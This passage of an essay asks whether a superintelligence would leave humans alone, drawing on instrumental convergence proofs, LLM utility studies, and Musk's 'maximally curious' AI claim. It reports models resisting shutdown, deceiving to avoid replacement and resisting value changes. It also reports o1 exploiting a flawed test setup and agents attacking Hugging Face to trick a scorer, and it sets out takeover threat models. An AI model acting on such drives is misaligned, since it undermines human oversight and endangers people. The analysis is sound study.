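If intelligence favoured certain values, one might expect models to become more alike in what they want as they become more capable. Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues looked for patterns of this kind in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, asked language models again and again which of two outcomes they preferred, and fitted a utility function to the choices. In their method, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because a model does not always give the same answer. The probability that the model prefers x to y is:

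P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2 and y of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1/1 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models made choices that fitted a single utility function better, and they less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The utilities of larger models were also more similar to one another. The models had learned from much of the same text, which Mazeika and colleagues suggested might explain the similarity, so it may not be evidence of the convergence that Armstrong thought unlikely. Models that learn from the same text could become more alike as they learn it better, even if the text is wrong.

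The shared values were also not particularly kind. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed later, which is roughly what Häggström would expect of a mind that judges new goals by its present ones.

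Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raised a serious doubt about such results in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that small changes in the form of a question could greatly change a model's apparent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had made the models choose one of two outcomes. When Khan and her co-authors also allowed a neutral answer, the apparent preference for some nationalities over others became much weaker. A man forced to say which of his two daughters he would save may name one without valuing her life more. The same doubt applies to the utilities that seemed to converge, although the greater consistency of larger models still needs an explanation.

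Even a perfect measurement of these models would cover only minds that learned from human writing and that companies then trained to be polite and helpful. It could help predict what current methods will produce, at least for somewhat larger models, but it could not show what a superintelligence would value after redesigning itself or what a machine would value if it had learned from something other than human text.

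A better test of convergence would take models with bad values, make them much more capable without directly changing those values, and see whether the values improve. Nobody yet knows how to do this cleanly. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, training a model only to write code also changed its values.

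## Would indifferent machines leave humans alone?

The orthogonality thesis is an argument against expecting superintelligence to be kind, but Moravec's and Schmidhuber's claims didn't depend on kindness. Schmidhuber expected machines to give people about as much attention as people give ants, and thought this would keep people safe. He could accept everything Bostrom and Armstrong wrote about the thesis, because a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might still make them in the asteroid belt.

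A critic of the claim that indifferent machines would leave humans alone has to say what the machines would do instead. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would seek many of the same resources. Some of the matter and energy they would want is on Earth, where people depend on it.

### Drives that nobody programs

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk explaining the argument, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would behave much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting being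 turned off, copying itself onto other machines and stealing resources.

Omohundro began by arguing that the robot would have a strong reason to rewrite its own code, because a better algorithm would help it in every later game. If its designers forbade this, it would treat the ban as a problem to solve and might build a second program to do what it was not allowed to do itself. But a careless change could alter its goals, so it would first study itself closely and write those goals down clearly.

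It would also remove contradictions from its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could drive round the three cities forever, using up fuel without ending up better off. An agent that removes every such weakness ends up acting as if it had a single utility function.

The robot would then protect that function, because a robot that came to prefer draughts would play less chess. Omohundro allowed for some odd exceptions. In one, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when taking it would harm the agent, and shows this desire to its enemies to deter them.

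The robot would protect itself too, since it cannot play chess when it is off. In contrived tests, researchers have seen several current language models interfere with a shutdown or deceive people to avoid replacement, though they disagree about how much this reflects a goal of survival. Finally, the robot would try to get more space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal. Omohundro added that it would have no built-in concern for anyone it hurt.

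Existing chess programs do none of this. They choose moves on a board and have no model of the building they run in. The argument applies only to a machine that can plan and act in the wider world.

Bostrom turned these drives into the more cautious thesis of instrumental convergence. He listed five means that agents with very different goals would seek: survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He did not think every agent would want all five in every situation. A machine that could achieve more by handing its work to a successor, for example, might have no reason to survive.

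### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model partly to answer Tipler's claim that machines would not need to compete with people. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent chooses an action for each region. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter, so the model can represent an agent that has to build a rocket before it can act on Mars.

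When the agent stops, it adds up the value of every region's final state:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here n is the number of regions, sᵢ is the final state of region i, Uᵢ is the number the agent gives that state, and U(s) is the total. The agent follows whichever possible plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in a region that gives back whatever resources it borrows and produces some new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels take energy to make but later collect more than they cost. They proved three results about a region that offers a cheap lunch:

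- If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch borrows only resources that some best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
- If the agent cares about the region, but its state can change the total by at most Δu, then every best plan still takes resources from it whenever they would improve the outcome elsewhere by more than Δu.

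The last result limits how much a little concern can protect humans. The machine choosing a site for its neutrino detector subtracted 200 from the value of any plan that left the town without water, which was enough to save the lake. But if draining the lake would let it build instruments elsewhere worth an extra 300, it would drain the lake.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the Earth consists of four bits, each 0 or 1, and space consists of eight, of which four are already 1. The agent wants as many 1s in space as possible and is indifferent to the Earth. It can burn any bit, which permanently ruins the bit but yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it leaves the Earth alone, its best option is to burn two of the 0s in space and use the energy to change the other two, which gives it six 1s. If it burns the Earth's four bits instead, it can change all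 four 0s and end with eight. So its best plan destroys everything on Earth, even though space is twice as large.

Giving the agent some concern for the Earth's bits might not help. If it wanted 1s there as well, it would change the Earth's bits to 1 or burn them, and people who wanted their region to read 0110 would lose that pattern either way.

The model answers Tipler's argument because it allows a machine that finds more energy in space to take the Earth's energy too. The machine will leave the Earth alone only if taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought this unlikely, because a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and the living matter on it holds, on average, about ten times as much energy.

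They also used the model against Waser, since its agent cooperates with humans only while that pays better than force.

The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged, so the conclusion depends mainly on the assumptions. In their model, the agent can work out the result of every plan and cares only about the final state of the universe. One region can affect another only through the agent's resources. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model has no natural way to represent someone damaging the agent. The model also doesn't properly represent other powerful agents.

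A real machine would have to rely on guesses and rules of thumb. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that if the ideal agent would strip a region of its resources, a powerful machine that roughly resembled it would probably do so too, provided it could find out how. Their results give no reason to expect this of a machine that does not try to maximise anything.

### Machines that have had enough

The second and third results also assume that extra resources would still be useful. If all the bits in space were already 1, the agent would gain nothing by burning the Earth's resources. A machine with a modest goal might reach that point quickly and stop.

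Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it is hard to design a machine that will stop once it has met a limited goal. A machine built to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted them correctly. Suppose it calculates a 99.9999 per cent chance that it has succeeded, and building a much larger laboratory would raise that to 99.99999 per cent. If its utility function counts only the chance of success, it will build the laboratory. Designers could tell it to stop at 99 per cent, but then it might accept any plan that reached that threshold, including one that strips the Earth of its resources.

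Yudkowsky made further objections in 2024, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He argued that a lazy machine might find it easiest to build a second machine that was not lazy, and that companies have little use for AI that doesn't do much. If an AI escaped from OpenAI into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he wrote, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

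Yudkowsky added an example from a computer-security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a mistake in the test's set-up, and used it to start a new copy of the program that displayed the answer. He thought that training a model to solve hard problems makes it persistent in general. The example supports this, but it is weaker evidence that such a machine would gather resources without limit, because o1 needed only the answer.

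### Whether random goals favour survival

Some philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence is as strong as Bostrom thought. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagined a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and used decision theory to work out what it would tend to do. He found that it would favour choices that left less to chance, preserved its desires or gave it more options later. He found no general tendency towards survival, greater intelligence or more resources, and concluded that convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe.

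The result depends on how the machine's choices follow one another. If a machine can either let someone switch it off or stay on, and each choice leads to one outcome with a random utility, it will prefer to be off half the time. If staying on instead lets it choose later among three outcomes, each of the four possible outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so it will prefer to stay on three times out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Critics of Gallow can therefore argue that survival and resources matter because they keep options open. Gallow accepts that machines would tend to keep their options open, but he can reply that more resources do not always mean more options that the machine would want.

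In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney thought there was some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it might not help much in predicting what an agent will do. People often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thought the claim was more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, which is the case that worries Bostrom.

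These criticisms give little support to Schmidhuber or Moravec, because both expected machines to go into space at least partly for its energy and raw materials. If machines had no general tendency to seek resources, they would have less reason to leave Earth. An optimist who accepts that machines will take apart the asteroids for material has to explain why they would treat the Earth differently.

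### Ants, frogs and larger animals

Schmidhuber's main evidence was that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), Patrick Schultheiss, Sabine Nooten and colleagues carefully estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. They calculated that together these ants contain only about a fifth as much carbon as humanity. Schmidhuber's figure was therefore about five times too high, though he was right that ants are doing well.

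Ants may be a poor guide to what would happen to humans. A colony can live under a paving stone and feed on crumbs, and people gain little by removing it. Humans are large animals that need a lot of land, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures, so wild mammals are a closer comparison. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) that all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, compared with about 390 million for people and 630 million for their livestock. A later study by Greenspoon and colleagues, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), found that wild mammals, including those in the sea, weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850 and have lost more than half of that since.

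People caused much of this decline in pursuit of other things, such as wheat from ploughed grassland and oil from whales.

Schmidhuber's other example was frogs. He was right that people do not want to exterminate them, but people have still killed many of them. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Jennifer Luedtke and colleagues, 2023) reviewed about 8,000 amphibian species and found that about 41 per cent were at risk of extinction, with farming one of the main causes. People also spread a deadly skin fungus around the world by trading live amphibians. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Ben Scheele and colleagues, 2019) attributed the decline of at least 501 species to the disease and presumed 90 of them extinct.

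A superintelligence might do less accidental damage than people have done. The traders did not know about the fungus, but a much more intelligent mind might have predicted the epidemic and found an easy way to prevent it. However, it would need a reason to do so. People now protect some frogs and whales because they care about the animals or think they may need them.

The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to make the opposite point from Schmidhuber's. Answering questions on Reddit in 2015, he asked readers to imagine running a hydroelectric project that would flood an anthill. They would not hate ants, but they would still build the dam, and it would be "too bad for the ants".

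Both men were right about ants. Most ants live where nobody is building a dam, and ants as a whole survive when one valley is flooded. But humans all live on one planet, and a project on the scale of the solar system could make it uninhabitable.

### Trading with ants

A common reply to people who expect machines to trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argued that this reply mistakes the reason humans don't. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks or chasing other insects off crops, and people could not force them to do this work.

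She estimated that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so a colony might accept about $5 worth of sugar for a day of cleaning. In that time it could probably carry off more than the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor. The ants and the cafeteria would both gain, but nobody can explain the offer to the ants. Even a simple agreement would help, such as the ants leaving the kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden.

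Machines could talk to people, so this obstacle to trade would disappear. A machine about to flood a valley could at least tell people to leave. Grace also pointed out that a machine can be very powerful long before it does every job better than people, and that until then people would have something to sell.

She accepted that humans would eventually be less useful to machines than ants could be to humans. Her argument is good evidence that trade would continue for a while, but weak evidence that humans would be safe after that. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) gave the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them. Many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around. Soares thought that a sufficiently capable machine would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. A warning to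 leave the valley would also do little for people who have nowhere else to go.

### The Earth's share of the sunlight

Many optimists rely on the size of the solar system instead. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance d from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore:

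πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. This share is the square of the Earth's radius (about 6.37 × 10⁶ metres) divided by four times the square of its distance from the Sun (about 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres), or (4.06 × 10¹³) ÷ (8.95 × 10²²) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A machine that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only as much energy each year as the Sun gives off in about a seventieth of a second.

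Optimists conclude that machines would spare the Earth because they would hardly notice the loss. In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky agreed that the loss would be a tiny share of the machines' resources, but he rejected the conclusion. He compared it to the same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77. Arnault could easily send a stranger $77, but he will do it only if he wants to. Likewise, a machine that did not value anything on Earth would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss.

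Yudkowsky also asked why the solar system would need to be large if machines did care about people. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that wanted to keep people alive could therefore do so on one planet, and a larger solar system would not make an indifferent machine want to keep them alive.

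The analogy with Arnault is unfair in one respect. If he sent $77 to everyone who might ask for it, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion people. The machine would be dealing with only one planet, the home of the people who made it. But this difference matters only if the machine gives some weight to who made it, and an indifferent machine would not.

People also might not be able to buy the sunlight. They would have to use it to make something worth more to the machine than what the machine could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if a superintelligence were less productive than people.

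A machine that left humans alone would also give up more than the sunlight lost through the gap in its collectors. In his 2023 essay, Soares quoted Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Soares argued that an indifferent machine would have reasons to burn the forests for energy to launch probes quickly, and to take all the sunlight, which would leave the Earth to freeze.

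### How little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied to Soares in the discussion under the essay. He thought there was about an even chance that billions of people would die if AI took over, but that Soares had explained poorly why the danger was so high. He guessed that a machine would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, so even a very weak preference for keeping them alive would outweigh the benefit.

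Christiano compared this with human behaviour. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment, and even to respect gods they don't believe in. He thought minds usually have messy preferences, and that there were many ways an AI could come to care slightly about people, since they had created it and it had dealt with them.

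In his view, the larger drawback of sparing people would be delay. Machines that built factories as fast as they could would wreck the climate long before they finished enclosing the Sun. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while people use about 20 terawatts of energy. If machines on the Earth doubled their energy use every year from today's human level, after about thirteen years they would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. To radiate twice as much heat, the Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 19 per cent, which would raise the average surface temperature from 15°C to roughly 70°C.

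Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the machines by about a month. As the universe expands, some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach each year. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. A month's delay would then mean losing about one part in sixty billion, which fits Christiano's estimate.

The third result of Benson-Tilsen and Soares implies that a machine that cares about the Earth by at most Δu will spare it if using the Earth's resources elsewhere would gain the machine less than Δu. Christiano's estimates suggest that a very small Δu might be enough. But he noted that a weak preference in the other direction would matter just as much. A machine that slightly preferred to have a data centre where the Earth's cities are, or that disliked waiting, might kill everyone for a very small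 gain.

Soares replied that his essay was only about machines that are completely indifferent to people. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected it to make changes to suit its own taste, much as people who say they love wolves have often settled for pugs, and he didn't count a modified copy of humanity as survival.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that training gives AI systems preferences that can differ strangely from what the trainers wanted, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar that artificial sweeteners now satisfy. They thought that whatever such a machine wanted, happy, free people would almost never be the best way to get it. In their view, humans would not make the best workers, trading partners or even pets. They also expected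 the machines' industry to heat the Earth until people could not live there.

Few possible goals may be best served by keeping people as they are. But a machine with many weak preferences might devote some resources to each, as people do, instead of devoting everything to the strongest. If one of those preferences were for preserving people, a small share of the machine's resources could be enough for humanity. The outcome depends on how training shapes a machine's weaker preferences, and nobody can yet predict that for a superintelligence.

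### Payment and the fear of being watched

Christiano gave another reason why a machine might spare people without caring about them. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, people could promise to run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has defeated humanity, and to reward the AI if it treats the simulated people well. A machine that had really won could not be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations.

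Suppose a superintelligence thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is being tested and that, if so, it would lose a thousandth of everything it could have by killing people. The expected loss is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, about twice what it would gain by taking the Earth's sunlight, so it would leave a gap in its solar collectors to let that sunlight through.

The calculation works only if the machine thinks the testers want it to spare people. A different hypothetical tester might reward it for using all the sunlight, and the machine would have to decide which tester was more likely. It might also find proof that its world was real. Humans who had lost control of the future would have nothing to offer it, so the reward would have to come from people elsewhere who had kept control of their own future.

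Soares thought it plausible that a machine would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens who wanted them. He did not count on this, and he had called other arguments of this type "mumbojumbo". In any case, people who survived as stored records would not have been left alone.

Estimates of how many people would die after an AI takeover vary. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a large share of people would die but that human extinction seemed unlikely. He stressed that the subject was very speculative. In the discussion under Soares's essay, one participant gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, and no data exist to test them.

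They also concern machines that may care a little or expect some reward. Someone who relies on either possibility has given up Schmidhuber's argument that people would be safe because machines would take no interest in them.

### A second superintelligence

Soares thought that even a machine with no use for the Earth's resources would have a reason to act against humanity, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. People alone might be no threat to the first machine, but a new one with different goals could compete with it for the rest of the universe. He argued that killing people would be easier than watching them all or making everything the first machine built strong enough to withstand whatever they made next.

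Carl Shulman replied that a superintelligent civilisation would need few resources to watch people. It could assign several AI guards to every person. At a kilowatt per person, guarding eight billion people would take eight terawatts, or about two parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output. Christiano also thought that an advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources.

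These replies work best for a machine that is already secure. Christiano himself thought many people might die earlier, while machines were still weak or fighting one another. A machine fighting a rival can't easily spare guards, and it might lose the war if it is delayed by a few days. It might also threaten people to make them give in, and then carry out the threats.

Even a secure machine would have to keep some control over the Earth. If it flew away, as Schmidhuber's might, people could start building a second superintelligence right away. To prevent this, it would have to leave guards who could inspect every computer factory and stop any research that worried them. People might live long, comfortable lives under these guards, but they would not be free to build what they liked.

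## Would a mind that wants to understand protect what it studies?

Elon Musk hopes that a superintelligence would never become indifferent to people, because it would always find them interesting. In July 2023, two days after launching his AI company xAI, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

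Musk preferred making a machine curious to programming morality into it, Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* reported. He gave two reasons in a follow-up discussion. Someone would have to choose whose morality to program, and a machine that knew exactly what people meant by "good" might flip and do the opposite. The blogger Scott Alexander, who quoted that discussion in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), doubted that machines often flip this way. He added that if they did, a curious machine could flip too and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

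Schmidhuber's 2017 forecast in The Hindu also began with machines that were interested in people, but he expected the interest to fade once they understood life and civilisation. Musk thinks people will be safe while machines find them interesting, so on his view Schmidhuber's machines would become dangerous at that point. Schmidhuber thinks people will be safe because the machines will lose interest and leave, which Musk's machine would never do. Musk also compared people with rocks, while Schmidhuber compared them with other machines, which are much stronger competition for a machine's interest.

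### What is known about Musk's sources

The resemblance does not show that Musk borrowed the idea from Schmidhuber, since two people can easily notice independently that humans are more interesting than asteroids. Musk has named several books he admires, but his admiration for them is also weak evidence of where he found this argument.

In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a tweet that also called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book may help explain his fear, but it is an unlikely source for his remedy. Two years earlier, Bostrom had warned against assuming that a superintelligence would have the traits people associate with wisdom, including scientific curiosity.

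Musk has also said that the best realistic future would resemble the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. In these books, machines called Minds run a civilisation in which people live in comfort and have no real control over the Minds. The Minds stay and look after people because they have inherited some of their makers' outlook, not because they are curious. In *Look to Windward* (2000), machines built without any of that outlook always leave the physical universe at once, much as Golem did.

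Musk told his biographer Ashlee Vance that he learned from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that finding the right question is harder than answering it. He repeated the thought in a 2025 interview with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath (transcribed by The Singju Post). He has also called his religion "one of curiosity" (Mollman, 2024, *Elon Musk says his religion is ‘one of curiosity’*). Adams's story is less reassuring about how people would fare in such a search. The Earth is a computer built to discover the ultimate question, and people are part of it. After the Earth is destroyed, its owners try to buy a surviving human's brain and dice it, in case the question is inside.

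Musk's quarrel with the Google co-founder Larry Page is better documented, though mostly by Musk. He testified about it in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded and later left. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he dated the quarrel to a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted an AI utopia. Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quoted his testimony that Page thought this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Page then called him a speciesist, someone who cares more about humans than about a machine that might be sentient.

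Musk has told this story often, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted, but his retellings don't corroborate it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard Musk and Page argue at a party, confirmed in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page used the word, but did not report the remark about extinction. He described Page as believing that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution. The quarrel helps explain why Musk wants humans to survive, but not why he thinks an AI's curiosity would save them.

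### The claim in 2025 and 2026

At a 2025 event with President Trump and Saudi royalty, Musk talked more about truth than about curiosity. He described xAI's goal as a "maximally truth seeking" AI because, he said, an untruthful AI cannot understand the universe (PolitiQuote transcript, *Elon Musk Discusses Robotics and Innovation with President Trump and Saudi Royalty*).

He gave a fuller version in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a mind that wants to understand the universe has to exist, so it will want intelligence to last and spread. It must also be curious about everything, including where humanity will go, so it will want humanity to continue and expand. Only the second half of this argument gives the machine a reason to keep people. The first half is about the machine's own survival, which instrumental convergence predicts that machines with almost any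 goal would want, including those that regard people as a threat.

Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe but do not try to spread chimpanzees. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. When Patel asked if this was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would remind Grok to do so. He did not expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. He admitted that Grok might not stick to its mission, and that he was talking about probabilities.

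Musk had also moved closer to the view he attributes to Page. He told Patel that it would be good if intelligence, "ideally" including human intelligence, spread into the future. But he also called himself very pro-human and said he wanted people to be at least "along for the ride". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi concluded that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survived.

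Later in 2026 Musk talked more about giving machines values directly. In court he compared AI to a very smart child whose parents cannot control it once it grows up but can teach it to be honest and good, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July he told The Economist that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, and did not dispute a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would end humanity, according to the Chinese journalist 赵 (Zhao) in *马斯克最新访谈*. In a December interview described in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026), he said he wanted to imbue AI with American values such as freedom of thought and action, which he pointed out much of the world does not share. Adding these values would be unnecessary if curiosity alone led to them.

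### When the goal is knowledge

Long before 2023, researchers had worried about machines that seek knowledge. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which credits Minsky only tentatively, describes a version in which the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process.

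The example works because nobody knows how much computing a proof would take. If the machine tried every possible proof, starting with the shortest, each extra bit of length would double the number of candidates. A computer a million times larger would therefore reach proofs only about 20 bits longer, or two or three characters of text. A cleverer machine would search more selectively, but more computers would still help it until it found the proof. If the hypothesis is true but can't be proved from the axioms the machine accepts, the search would never end.

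Bostrom made a similar argument about a machine that calculates the digits of pi, which go on forever. He thought the machine would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove anything that threatened it. It might cooperate with people for years, then destroy them once it expected that doing so would get it more digits. The same reasoning applies to any goal of knowing more, as long as there is always something left to learn and more resources would help.

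A machine that wants knowledge only as a means, like the sand-counter, can have enough of it. Bostrom explained that in decision theory, a piece of information is worth the difference between the best result an agent can expect with it and the best it can expect without it, so a fact that would not change any decision is worth nothing. A mind that values understanding for its own sake has no such reason to stop learning, so the kind of mind that Musk's argument requires would also want the most resources.

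METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face seemed to be motivated mostly by curiosity about how an automated scorer worked (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They hoped to trick the scorer, so their curiosity was a means to an end. The investigators covered one week of one incident and judged the agents' motives from their written reasoning, so the case shows very little about what a superintelligence would do if it were curious for its own sake.

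"Understanding the universe" can also describe very different goals. Alexander pointed out that a machine that wanted to be certain of every fact about the solar system could achieve this by emptying it, since there would be nothing left to be wrong about. A machine that was curious about existing people but not possible ones might forbid anyone to have children, because children would complicate its work. If it measured interest by complexity, it might replace people with random noise. Schmidhuber's formula avoids that last mistake, but designers could choose a different formula.

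Musk's argument works only if the machine cares specifically about how humanity will develop and prefers that development to continue for a long time. If it only wants to know how humanity ends, it can find out by destroying humanity.

Machines with these different goals could behave alike during training. Alexander imagined trainers who reward an AI whenever it does something curious, until it uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. The trainers would still not know which kind of curiosity they had produced. He therefore preferred to begin with AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started cutting people up, but a machine built to be curious above all else might not stop. An obedient machine would obey a tyrant too. Still, Alexander thought a world where many people gave orders to their own machines would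 probably go better than one governed by a single goal that nobody could take back.

### From interest to welfare

In a video that circulated early in 2026, quoted in The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, Musk said that a curious and truthful AI would "probably foster humanity". Fostering humanity involves more than finding it interesting. A mind may find humans interesting without wanting them to exist. It may also want them to exist but not to be free, or want them to be free but not to fare well.

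Interest in something can lead a researcher to destroy it. In 1964 Donald Currey, a graduate student, had a bristlecone pine in Nevada cut down to learn its age. He counted more than 4,800 rings, which made it the oldest tree anyone had dated. Currey had nothing against the tree, and he would have left it standing if it hadn't interested him. Alexander made the same point with fruit flies, which fascinate many researchers and usually die in the laboratory. A superintelligence could probably find out a tree's age without cutting it down, but if that method was slower, it would still need a reason to choose it.

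A curious mind might also be satisfied with a record of what it studies. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Scientists have since sequenced the virus's genome, and two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, keep frozen samples. Researchers are still interested in the virus, but almost nobody wants it to spread again. A machine could likewise keep scans of every person and see no need for living people.

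A superintelligence that wanted to see people act could simulate them. Alexander predicted that a maximally curious one would scan all humans, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and run many rough simulations to learn the general principles of intelligent life. To save effort, it might leave out whatever did not affect its results. He compared this to the video game SimCity, whose residents are little more than bundles of preferences about traffic. Such residents presumably feel nothing, and a machine that was not studying feelings would have no reason to simulate feelings.

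Zoos and Musk's protected zones for chimpanzees at least keep the animals in existence. But scientists' interest in chimpanzees has often harmed the animals. American laboratories infected them with hepatitis and HIV because they are so similar to humans. In 2015, the US National Institutes of Health decided to retire its last research chimpanzees, after experts had found most such research unnecessary and many people had objected to it. It took reasons other than scientific interest, including concern for the animals, to get them out of the laboratories. Bernal's human zoo, with its secret experiments, would have the same problem.

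Curiosity may give a machine one good reason to leave people free, because it can't find out where humanity would go by itself while steering it. However, that is also a reason not to help. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to learn what the disease does when untreated. The men lived at home and went about their lives, but doctors lied to them about their illness and kept penicillin from them after it had become the standard treatment, because curing them would have ended the study.

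Even a machine that did intervene might not make people happy. Alexander suggested that it might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He noted that scientists have occasionally created colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to tests such as how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. Shin recalled a 1967 short story in which a computer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

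Happy people may well produce more science and music than miserable ones, so a curious machine might have some reason to want people to be happy. But if it had learned everything it could from peace, it would have the same sort of reason to start a war. A machine would reliably want people to do well only if it valued their well-being for its own sake.

### Whether people are the most interesting use of the Earth

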